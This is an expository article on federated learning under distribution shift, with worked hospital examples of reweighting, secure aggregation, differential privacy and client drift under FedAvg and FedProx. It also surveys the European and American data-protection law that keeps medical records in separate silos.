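# Federated learning under distribution shift: combining models trained on separate data silos

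## Data silos, target populations and the kinds of distribution shift

Federated learning is a family of methods for training one statistical model on data that several parties hold and do not pool. Each party computes a result from its own records and sends it to a coordinator, which combines the results into a shared model. Medical records are the usual example. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, points out that the total number of patients may be large while their records are spread across many health systems, and that cost, privacy and regulation are obstacles to building one central dataset.

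McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, widened the definition to cover organisations such as hospitals and banks. They call this version "cross-silo" and say it typically has 2 to 100 participants, whereas the phone version can have as many as ten billion devices. Under their definition, the raw data stay where they are, and only updates made for the learning task leave. Google has since relaxed that condition. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, define federated learning by participants' control over their data. They describe a production system in which phones encrypt the training data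 and upload them to server hardware that can decrypt them only for programs listed in a public log.

### The set-up and one round of federated averaging

A silo is an organisation or site that holds data it does not share in raw form; technical papers often call it a "client". The server is the party that receives models, updates or summaries from the silos and combines them. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters w, that predicts an outcome Y (such as death in hospital) from an input X (such as a patient's age and laboratory values). The loss measures how bad a single prediction is, for instance by the squared difference between the prediction and what happened. Training adjusts w until the average loss is small. The target population is the people or cases the finished model will be used on, such as the silos' own future patients or patients elsewhere.

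Suppose silo i holds n_i records and all silos together hold N. Write F_i(w) for the average loss of the model on silo i's records. McMahan and colleagues set out to minimise

F(w) = Σ_i (n_i/N) F_i(w),

which is just the average loss over all N records, each counted once. Their algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), works towards this in communication rounds. One round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters w to the silos.
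2. Each silo starts from w, runs gradient descent on its own records (small steps in the direction that lowers the loss) and arrives at its own parameters w_i.
3. The silos send their w_i back, and the server replaces w with the weighted average Σ_i (n_i/N) w_i.

When the clients are phones, the server picks a random fraction of them each round. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists FedAvg and its variants among the most widely used algorithms.

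The weights n_i/N make the average of the w_i equal to one step on the pooled data when every silo takes exactly one step using all of its records, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Taking several local steps per round saves communication, but the equality then fails and the silos' models can drift apart. The common starting point also matters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network.

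### Silos that differ, and a target that differs

Most work on uneven data in federated learning concerns silos that differ from one another. A separate problem arises when the target population differs from all the silos taken together. Listo Zec, Breitholtz and Johansson (2025), in *Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning*, write it down as follows. Let S_i(X,Y) be the distribution of inputs and outcomes at silo i, and let T(X,Y) be the target distribution. The silos' size-weighted aggregate is

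S̄ = Σ_i (n_i/N) S_i.

FedAvg's weights are correct when T = S̄, and papers usually leave this assumption unstated. When T differs from S̄, the averaged update is a biased estimate of the step that would lower the loss on the target, even with one local step per round and however much data there is.

Either problem can occur without the other. Ten clinics may have very different patients who together match the population the model will serve, which makes training harder but leaves the objective correct. Or the clinics may all have the same mix of young patients, while the model is deployed in a nursing home. Federated averaging will then run smoothly but optimise the model for the wrong population.

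Researchers often miss the second problem because they test the model on held-out records from the silos that trained it. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, held out some records at every participating client and also held out some clients entirely. They call the difference in expected loss between unseen data at participating clients and data at absent clients the participation gap, and they found significant gaps on all six of their image and text tasks. When they divided handwritten digits among clients artificially, so that digit frequencies differed, they found almost no gap. Dividing the digits by writer produced a clear gap, even though digit frequencies varied less between clients. Experiments with artificial label splits may therefore understate the problems that real silos cause. Yuan and colleagues also assume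 that absent and participating clients come from the same population, so the gap closes as more clients join. If the target is outside that population, recruiting more silos of the same kind may not help.

Hospitals differ enough for distribution shift to matter. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals using a non-federated model that predicts death within two weeks. Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the other way round. They suggest that community hospitals' larger share of nursing-home admissions may be part of the reason. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of medical AI in clinical use. The systems were more accurate than clinicians within the country or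 city where they were developed (82.9% against 77.3%). Elsewhere, the systems' accuracy was 74.1% and the clinicians' was 76.3%, a difference that chance could explain. The two groups contain different studies, so the gap of almost nine points between the systems' scores doesn't measure how much any one model's accuracy fell.

### Covariate shift, label shift and outcome shift

Let p and q be two populations, which may be two silos or a silo and the target. A joint distribution factors in two ways: P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y). The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between p and q.

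- Covariate shift: p(X) ≠ q(X), but p(Y|X) = q(Y|X). One hospital treats younger patients than another, yet patients with the same age and test results face the same risk in both.
- Label shift: p(Y) ≠ q(Y), but p(X|Y) = q(X|Y). Influenza is commoner in January than in June, yet it causes the same symptoms in both months.
- Outcome shift: p(Y|X) ≠ q(Y|X). Patients who look identical in the records have different risks in the two places.

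The names of these shifts vary between papers, so it is safer to check each paper's notation. Avent and colleagues call the last case concept shift, while Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) call it posterior drift in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) puts label shift under covariate shift.

Covariate shift and label shift usually can't both describe the same data, because changing P(X) while holding P(Y|X) fixed generally changes P(X|Y). Both can hold in special cases, such as some in which the input fully determines the label. Outcome shift is common in the kind of tables that hospitals and banks keep. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts tables with photographs, which people label in much the same way everywhere. In tables, missing variables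 and hidden confounders change P(Y|X). If frailty raises mortality but nobody records it, two hospitals whose patients differ in frailty will show an outcome shift even though the biology is the same. Real federations probably contain a mixture of all these effects, as Avent and colleagues note.

### Reweighting by the density ratio

Covariate shift has a standard correction. Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs at a silo and q(x) their distribution in the target. The density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x) is how much more common an input is in the target than in the silo. Then

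E_target[loss] = E_silo[r(X) · loss],

because multiplying p(x) by q(x)/p(x) leaves q(x), and P(Y|X) is the same on both sides. In training, the silo multiplies each record's loss by r(x) and proceeds as before. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the result to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. Under label shift the same device works with the ratio q(y)/p(y).

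The correction works only if the silo holds some records of every kind that occurs in the target, since no weight can make up for absent patients. Someone must also know or estimate q(x), which requires disclosing some information about the target's inputs. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory assumes that the ratio is bounded above or known exactly.

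Reweighting also reduces precision, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites earlier work showing that it can greatly increase variance. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same variance. If the weights w_j sum to one, it is approximately 1/Σ_j w_j². For ten records with equal weights it is 10, but it falls to 3.6 if one record carries half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally.

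### Two hospitals and a target

Hospital A has 9,000 patients, 80% of them young. Hospital B has 1,000 patients, 30% of them young. Half of the target population is young. The risk of a complication is 5% for the young and 20% for the old in both hospitals and the target population, so this is pure covariate shift. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the model here is a single number, the predicted share of patients who will have the complication.

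| | Patients | Young | Share with complication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 9,000 | 80% | 8% |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 30% | 15.5% |
| Target | – | 50% | 12.5% |

Weighting A and B by size gives a complication rate of 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15.5% = 8.75%, but the true rate in the target population is 12.5%. Per thousand target patients, the combined model predicts about 88 complications and 125 occur. Adding more patients at A and B in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

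To reweight by age at A, we use density ratios of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the young and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the old, so the estimate becomes 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 12.5%. At B the ratios are about 1.67 and 0.71, which also give 12.5%. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size from 9,000 to 5,760 at A and from 1,000 to 840 at B, a modest loss here.

A model that took age as an input would have learnt the 5% and the 20% from either hospital and needed no reweighting. Covariate shift is a problem when the model is too simple to capture P(Y|X), or when the silos have few records of a kind that is common in the target population.

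The correction also assumes that the shift is covariate shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are not enough to identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target without an assumption about the shift that determines the target's P(Y|X). Different assumptions can give very different answers from the same data. At hospital A, complications fall on 360 young and 360 old patients, so half of the patients with the complication are young, compared with 83% of those without it. Under label shift, the target, which is half young, would therefore need a complication rate of 100%. B's records show that label shift is the wrong assumption here, because fewer than one in ten of its complications fall on the young, and label shift would require half,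 as at A. With less lopsided numbers and a single silo, the wrong assumption could give a plausible figure.

Now suppose that old patients at B have a 30% risk instead of 20%. Reweighting A's data still gives 12.5%, but reweighting B's gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. Pooling the records first and then reweighting by age gives 13.9%, because the pool contains 1,800 old patients from A and 700 from B, with an average risk of 22.8%. The pooled estimate is correct only if the target's old patients resemble A's and B's in those same proportions, which there is no reason to expect.

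We cannot tell which of these figures is right from the two hospitals' records and the ages of the target's patients. We need either outcome data from the target or a further assumption. Known outcomes for a hundred of the target's old patients would let us estimate a 20% risk with a standard error of 4 percentage points, enough to detect the ten-point disagreement but not to settle it beyond doubt. Alternatively, we could assume that the target's old patients are like A's. Wang and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the target's outcome relation is some mixture of the silos' relations, which leaves every value from 12.5% to 17.5% possible.

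### What the silos may know about the target

How much anyone knows about the target therefore decides which methods are available. There are four main cases:

- Nothing. The server sees only what the silos send, and the most it can do is guard against a stated range of possible targets.
- Label proportions. Listo Zec and colleagues give the example of a new shop whose owner knows the share of sales in each product category but has kept no customer records. If label shift is the right description, T(Y) is the only part of the target that is missing.
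- Unlabelled inputs. The target site has its patients' ages and test results without their outcomes. It can estimate density ratios from these, but P(Y|X) in the target stays open.
- Some labelled data. The target site can now check the silos' outcome relations against its own. In *A New Targeted-Federated Learning Framework for Estimating Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025), the target site sends out summaries such as the means of its covariates, the silos use them to reweight their records, and each silo returns its summary in a single round. Setting every silo's weight to zero turns the estimator into the one that the target site could have computed alone.

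## Why raw data stay apart and what shared models still reveal

### Laws, contracts and commercial secrecy

European and American law both allow hospitals to pool patient records under certain conditions, and each additional hospital or country adds more. In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent or scientific research that EU or national law provides for. The same article lets member states add conditions for health and genetic data, so a consortium in five countries may face five sets of rules. Records may leave the EU if the Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, if the exporter supplies safeguards such as standard contract clauses, or under a few narrow exceptions. The Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank, calls the transfer of European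 data into global pooled datasets a legal liability. This fairly describes the exporter's risk, but transfers that meet these conditions are lawful.

The American counterpart is the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which binds healthcare providers and insurers. A hospital may share records for research with the patient's authorisation, with a waiver from a review board, or as a "limited data set" under a data use agreement. It may also share them freely once they are de-identified, most simply by removing 18 kinds of identifier. These include most geographic detail below the state level and exact ages above 89, which would be useful for studying distribution shift. The rule has no provision on model parameters, so the hospital must judge whether a model's parameters could identify anyone.

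Some laws restrict where data may go even if the patient consents. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars or restricts deals that give China, Russia and four other countries access to bulk data on Americans. The threshold is 10,000 people for health records and 100 for genomes, and the rule applies even to de-identified data.

Commercial secrecy can keep data apart even when no patient is involved. EU law protects a trade secret only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that hands its data to competitors without strict contracts may lose the protection. In *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx et al., 2023), ten pharmaceutical companies kept their compound libraries hidden from one another while jointly training models of how chemical compounds behave. Hospitals have similar motives, since their records show prices, case mix and outcomes. Their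 contracts with patients, funders and software suppliers may also limit how they can use the data.

### The European Health Data Space and the pending GDPR amendment

The European Health Data Space Regulation, an EU law to make health data easier to reuse, entered into force in March 2025. Its chapter on research and other secondary uses applies only from 26 March 2029, according to the text on EUR-Lex. For some categories, such as genomic data, Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted* gives 2031. Researchers will then send one application covering several countries to a health data access body. This national office must decide within three months, but may take three more. Researchers will receive anonymised data unless they show that their purpose requires pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names. Patients may opt out at any time without giving a reason.

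This system is only partly federated, because records from several hospitals can end up in one place. After granting a permit, the access body collects the records from the hospitals and opens them to the researcher inside a secure processing environment, a locked-down computer system from which only non-personal data may leave. National bodies may prefer federated analysis. Health-RI's *Analysing data (use of data)*, a Dutch specification, reserves the access body's environment for analyses that cannot be federated, citing the regulation's recital 80 on bringing the questions to the data. According to a 2024 note from the Council of the EU on the negotiated text, storage and processing for secondary use must take place in the EU, with exceptions for countries whose protection the Commission has found adequate.

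The GDPR may change. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. This would have helped the server in a federation, which usually cannot tell whose records were used to compute an update. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states kept the existing definition in their October 2026 position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that this position also includes targeted exemptions for scientific research and a derogation for using sensitive data in AI development, with extra safeguards. Negotiations start only once the European Parliament also has a position. An article by Turki of 17 November 2026, listed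 on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, still describes the changes as planned, and the existing text applies until they pass.

That text leaves some room for argument. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every recipient, because it matters whether the recipient could realistically identify anyone. Whether a server could identify someone from a model update is partly a technical question.

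### When a trained model counts as anonymous

European regulators addressed the legal side in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities sit together. It rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, because information about the people in the training set may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model is anonymous if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

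- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical inference;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

The assessment is case by case and covers all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The result may differ between a public model and one that only employees can access. Regulators should also look at how the developer trained the model, and the EDPB names differential privacy (described below) as a relevant technique. Attack tests also count as evidence, but only of resistance to the attacks tested.

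The part about direct access matters most for a federation, because every silo receives the full parameters in every round. Filtering the finished model's answers therefore doesn't protect against a curious participant. Unlawful processing at one silo can also have legal consequences for the others. The GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, but an organisation that deploys a model that isn't anonymous must have checked that nobody developed it by processing personal data unlawfully. A hospital in a federation would have to make that check for records it has never seen.

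The opinion concerns trained models. The closest guidance on the updates that silos exchange during training is *Federated Learning* (2025), a technical briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection agency. The EDPS states that the briefing implies no policy position. It sees benefits in federated learning because less data moves and a single breach is unlikely to expose everything. But it warns against assuming that updates are anonymous and wants the re-identification assessment to cover the exchanged local models as well as the final one. Each silo also still needs a legal basis for training on its own records. The EDPS considers that reconstructing data from updates is complicated and in most cases may not be possible.

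### What shared updates reveal

In the simplest case, a patient's data can be reconstructed from a gradient by division. A logistic model predicts a patient's risk p from a weighted sum of inputs x plus a constant. For one patient with outcome y (1 for a complication, 0 for none), the gradient of the usual loss is (p − y)x for the weights and (p − y) for the constant. Suppose the model predicted a risk of 0.4 for a 71-year-old patient with a creatinine value of 1.8 who had a complication. The gradient is then −42.6 for age, −1.08 for creatinine and −0.6 for the constant. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 71 and 1.8, and the minus sign on the constant shows that the complication occurred.

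This division no longer recovers a patient's values when the gradient includes a second patient. If that patient is 40, has a creatinine of 1.0, had no complication and had a predicted risk of 0.2, the summed gradient is −34.6, −0.88 and −0.4. The division now gives an age of 86.5 and a creatinine of 2.2, which match neither patient. With 9,000 patients and a three-parameter model, the gradient is only three sums and reveals little about any one patient.

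Deep networks are different because they have far more parameters, each of which supplies another equation. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, started from random inputs and adjusted them until their gradient matched the real one. They recovered images pixel by pixel and sentences word by word from small batches. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, extended the attack to trained networks and larger images, and recovered some images even from gradients averaged over several images. Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *TabLeak*, obtained non-trivial reconstructions of tabular data from batches of up to 128 rows.

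An attacker may also learn something useful without rebuilding a record. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a known person's record was in the training data, which would reveal that person's diagnosis if all the patients had the same disease. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2019) inferred properties unrelated to the task, such as when a particular person first appeared in the photographs used to train a gender classifier.

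All these attacks need access to an individual silo's updates or to the model before and after them, and many need more. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some of the strongest attacks assumed knowledge of the private labels or of internal statistics of the batch, and became much weaker without that knowledge. Two studies from 2025 tested a wide range of attacks under more realistic conditions. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues found that the attacks have inherent limits against practical local training, depend heavily on the model, and often fail after simple processing of the gradients. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues judged the matching attacks the most practical kind, despite their poor performance.

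The risk from a dishonest server is harder to rule out. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) showed that a server can recover exact copies of records from large-batch updates by slightly modifying the network it sends out. Guo and colleagues consider attacks of this type easy to detect, but that only helps hospitals that inspect the models they receive.

On this evidence, a federation of large hospitals that take many local training steps and trust their server faces a low risk of reconstruction. The risk is higher for silos with few records, for large models and for anyone using a server they can't check. But the EDPB points out that failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. The finished model can also leak data. The discussion of FlexOlmo below includes measured rates of text extraction from the shared weights of language models.

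### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the silos' updates to the server. In the earlier example, hospital A had 720 complications and hospital B had 155. They want the server to receive only the total, 875. All parties do arithmetic modulo 10,000, so adding 1 to 9,999 gives 0.

1. A and B agree on a random number between 0 and 9,999 through a key exchange that the server cannot read. Say it is 6,318.
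2. A adds it to its count and sends 720 + 6,318 = 7,038.
3. B subtracts it and gets 155 − 6,318 = −6,163, which wraps around to 3,837. B sends that.
4. The server adds 7,038 and 3,837 to get 10,875, which wraps around to 875.

The server learns nothing about A from the number 7,038, because every possible count has exactly one mask that would produce it and all masks are equally likely. To average models, each silo multiplies its parameters by its number of records, rounds the results to whole numbers on a fine scale, and masks each one along with the number of records. The server then divides the summed parameters by the total number of records. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, gave every pair of participants its own mask. The participants also hold shares of one another's secrets, so that the masks of those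 who drop out can still be removed from the total.

With two silos, the protection works only against the server. If A learns the total, it can subtract its own 720 to get B's figure. With ten silos, nine would have to collude to work out the tenth's figure. A change in membership can also reveal a silo's count. If nine hospitals report the same counts as last month and a tenth has joined, the difference between the two totals is the tenth hospital's count. Cross-silo federations are often small enough for both problems to matter.

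Masking also stops the server from inspecting individual updates, which is a disadvantage when a silo sends a bad one, by accident or on purpose. The EDPS recommends both secure aggregation, to protect against leakage, and outlier checks on local updates, to protect against poisoning. But a server that sees only a masked sum cannot run those checks in their ordinary form.

### Differential privacy

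Secure aggregation does nothing about what the sum itself reveals. Differential privacy limits that by adding noise. The definition grew out of work by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs O,

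P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including a person's record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely as it would be without that record. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions.

One patient changes a count by at most 1, so the hospital adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 patients, which hardly matters for A's 720 complications.

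*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) describes a training method that limits each record's gradient to a maximum length, adds up the gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. Suppose the maximum length is 1, the model has 10,000 parameters and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The noise vector then has a length of about 100. After division by the number of patients, the noise in the average gradient has a length of about 0.011 for a hospital with 9,000 patients, 0.1 for one with 1,000 and 1 for one with 100. The average gradient can't be longer than 1, so at the smallest hospital the noise is at least as large as the gradient.

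One such step gives ε of about 4.4 with δ = 0.00001, already a fairly loose guarantee. Keeping that guarantee over 100 steps requires ten times as much noise in each step, though some of the noise averages out during training. Small silos can each add only a fraction of the noise if masking lets the server see only the sum of their updates, and a clinic with 100 patients then benefits from the thousands of records elsewhere. Without masking, the server sees the clinic's own update, so the clinic must add all of the noise itself. Splitting the noise relies on the other silos adding their parts.

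The calculation also depends on whom the guarantee protects, which here is one patient. If a federation of ten hospitals wanted to hide whether a whole hospital had taken part, the calculation would use ten contributions instead of 10,000 records. The same noise would then have a length of 10, while the signal would have a length of at most 1.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy more for unusual patients than for typical ones. The model predicts unusual patients badly, so their gradients tend to be long, and shortening them removes more of these patients' influence. There are also few such patients to average out the added noise. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a gender classifier that was less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and differential privacy widened the gap. If the target population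 resembles the rare patients, the average loss of accuracy on the silos' own data will understate the loss in that population.

### Correcting for shift from sums alone

To correct for distribution shift, someone must know how the silos differ from the target, and secure aggregation hides the silos' individual distributions. For pure covariate shift this turns out not to be an obstacle, because the correction needs only the distribution of all the silos together. The server can obtain the last row of this table without seeing the two above it:

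| | Young patients | Old patients | Complications, young | Complications, old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 7,200 | 1,800 | 360 | 360 |
| Hospital B | 300 | 700 | 15 | 140 |
| Sum | 7,500 | 2,500 | 375 | 500 |

The silos together are 75% young and the target is 50% young, so the density ratios are 0.5/0.75 = 0.667 for the young and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for the old. The server sends these two numbers out, the hospitals weight their complications by them, and the masked total is 375 × 0.667 + 500 × 2 = 1,250. Divided by 10,000 patients this is 12.5%, the true rate in the target. A silo with no old patients does no harm here so long as another silo has some. (With only two hospitals each could still work out the other's row, so a real federation would want more.)

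The same approach works whenever a silo can compute each record's weight from the record and numbers the server has broadcast. With many inputs, the silos and the target site can train a classifier to tell target records from silo records and convert its predictions into density ratios. The classifier's gradients are sums over records, so secure aggregation applies to them too. The approach also handles label shift, using totals per label, if the target's label proportions are known.

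Outcome shift is harder because the server does not receive each hospital's rate. If B's old patients have a 30% risk, the server receives only the pooled 22.8% from the earlier example. It can still use sums to detect that the hospitals' rates differ. The server broadcasts 22.8%, and each hospital returns its squared distance from that figure multiplied by its number of old patients, which is 1.41 at A and 3.63 at B. The masked total is 5.04, and dividing it by 0.228 × 0.772 gives about 29. If the two rates were the same, chance would push this result above 3.8 only one time in twenty. The test does not show which hospital differs or which one the target resembles.

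Dropping a harmful silo or giving it less weight therefore usually requires information about that specific silo. In FedPALS, for example, the silos share their label proportions with the server. The EDPS suggests that the server ask for statistics on local data and give more weight to some silos' parameters, treating similarity between datasets as a sign of quality. This could backfire under a shift. B differs from the others in size and age, but its 30% share of young patients is closer to the target's 50% than A's 80% is.

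Under differential privacy, strong reweighting requires more noise, because the noise must hide each record's influence and a large weight increases that influence. Reweighting A's records alone gave its old patients a weight of 2.5, so the noise must be 2.5 times as large as for a plain count. At ε = 1, this adds an error of 0.04 percentage points to the estimated complication rate, compared with a sampling error of 0.5 points. For a clinic with the same age mix but only 50 patients, the noise and the sampling error are each about 7 points, while the complication rate itself is 12.5%. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove.

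Coarse summaries of a silo lose much less accuracy when they are protected. B could publish its counts of 300 young and 700 old patients at ε = 1 with a typical error of 1.4 in each, which is accurate enough for choosing weights and still protects every patient. The counts would still reveal B's case mix to competitors, so a hospital with commercial concerns may refuse even when patient privacy is no obstacle. Similar summaries will be available for the target under the Health Data Space Regulation (EUR-Lex). From 2029, researchers can request an answer in anonymised statistical form, such as the age distribution of a region's patients, without access to the underlying records.

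## Federated averaging when silos differ

Local steps save communication in FedAvg, but when the silos' data differ, they also let the silos' models drift apart. The averaged model can then settle at a point that does not minimize the silos' average loss. This can happen even when the target population matches the silos' combined data, as it does in the experiments and calculations below unless stated otherwise.

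### Early experiments on uneven silos

McMahan and colleagues tested FedAvg on deliberately uneven data when they introduced it. They sorted images of handwritten digits by digit, cut them into 200 blocks and gave two blocks to each of 100 simulated silos, so most silos held only two digits. In a second task, a network predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with one silo for each of 1,146 speaking roles. A tenth of the silos took part in each round. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach 99% test accuracy on the digits and 54% on Shakespeare.

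| | One step per round | FedAvg, five passes over the data per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, shuffled | 626 | 20 |
| Digits, two per silo | 483 | 229 |
| Shakespeare, shuffled | 2,488 | 192 |
| Shakespeare, one role per silo | 3,906 | 41 |

On the digits, uneven silos reduced the saving from 31-fold to twofold, and three of the eight FedAvg settings that McMahan and colleagues tried were slower than taking one step per round. On Shakespeare, the uneven split was easier, which they conjectured was because some roles have a lot of text, making long local training worthwhile. But with very many local passes, FedAvg could stall or diverge on this task. The round counts are somewhat optimistic because McMahan and colleagues tuned the step size for each setting and scored each run by the best accuracy it had reached so far.

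Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, measured how much accuracy FedAvg loses when silos differ. They divided each of three datasets among ten silos. One dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small photographs in ten classes. FedAvg reached 81% accuracy on it when each silo had a random share of the photographs, 67% when each had two classes and 44% when each had one. With smaller batches, the one-class figure was 33%.

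They also measured how uneven a silo is by summing the absolute differences between its label proportions and those of all silos combined. The sum is 0 for a silo that matches the overall proportions and 1.8 for a silo with only one of ten classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78% at 1.08, 69% at 1.62 and 44% at 1.8. Hospitals A and B from the earlier example, with complication rates of 8% and 15.5%, score only 0.015 and 0.135, so one-class silos are an extreme case. However, the measure ignores differences in inputs such as age.

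Zhao and colleagues addressed this problem by giving every silo some shared data. When each silo held only one class, a shared set one tenth the size of the silos' own data raised accuracy from 44% to 74%. Hospitals could do this only if they had suitable records that they were allowed to share.

Later tests showed that long local training can cancel the saving in rounds. In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic model on handwritten characters, sorted by class among 100 silos, and counted the rounds to 50% accuracy. Training with one step per round took 317 rounds. FedAvg took 258 with one pass over the data per round, 428 with five and more than 1,000 with twenty. But when they drew just 10% of each silo's data at random from the whole collection, FedAvg with twenty passes per round took only 18 rounds.

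### Drift in a two-silo example

A model with a single parameter w is enough to show where the error comes from. Two equally weighted silos have the losses

F_i(w) = (a_i/2)(w − c_i)².

Here c_i is the value of w that minimizes silo i's loss, and the curvature a_i sets how steeply that loss rises on either side. Silo 1 has a = 1 and c = 0, and silo 2 has a = 9 and c = 1. The average loss is lowest where the two gradients cancel, w + 9(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = 0.9.

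A gradient step with step size η multiplies the distance from w to c_i by 1 − ηa_i. After K steps, silo i has therefore covered a share s_i = 1 − (1 − ηa_i)^K of the distance to its own optimum, and its parameter is

w_i = w + s_i(c_i − w).

The server's average stops changing when s_1(c_1 − w) + s_2(c_2 − w) = 0, so FedAvg settles at

w = (s_1c_1 + s_2c_2)/(s_1 + s_2).

With η = 0.1, s_1 is 1 − 0.9^K and s_2 is 1 − 0.1^K.

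| Local steps K | s_1 | s_2 | FedAvg settles at | Average loss there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.234 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.442 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

With one step, the shares are in the ratio 1 to 9, the same as the curvatures, and the answer is right. Silo 2 has almost reached its optimum after two steps and barely moves afterwards, while silo 1 continues towards 0. As the number of steps grows, the server's result approaches the plain average of the two optima, although the same distance from the optimum raises silo 2's loss nine times as much as silo 1's.

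A smaller step size reduces the error but slows training. With η = 0.01 and ten local steps, FedAvg settles at 0.86, but each round closes only 35% of the remaining gap, compared with 83% at η = 0.1. Taking one local step per round at η = 0.1 closes 50% and leads to the right value. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that drift can slow FedAvg even if every silo takes part in every round and uses all its records.

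Extrapolation can remove much of the error without changing the local steps. In *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024), the server runs FedAvg twice, for instance with different step sizes, and combines the results. In the example, ten local steps give 0.865 with η = 0.01 and 0.825 with η = 0.02. Doubling the first result and subtracting the second gives 0.904. The silos store nothing extra, but they have to train twice.

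Drift disappears if one value suits both silos. If c = 1 for both, FedAvg settles at 1 for any number of steps. A large network that can fit every silo's records at once comes close to this case, which may be why larger networks help. Jian and Liu (2025) prove in *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* that the effect of differences between silos shrinks as a network gets wider and vanishes at infinite width.

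### FedProx

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed FedProx, which penalises a silo's model for moving away from the one the server sent. If w_t is the server's current model, silo i minimises

F_i(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖²,

so each local step becomes w ← w − η[∇F_i(w) + μ(w − w_t)]. Setting μ to 0 gives FedAvg. The silos and the server exchange the same models as before, so FedProx adds no traffic and works with secure aggregation. The only addition is the choice of μ, for which Li and colleagues tried four values between 0.001 and 1 on each dataset. They also suggest raising μ when the loss rises and lowering it when the loss falls.

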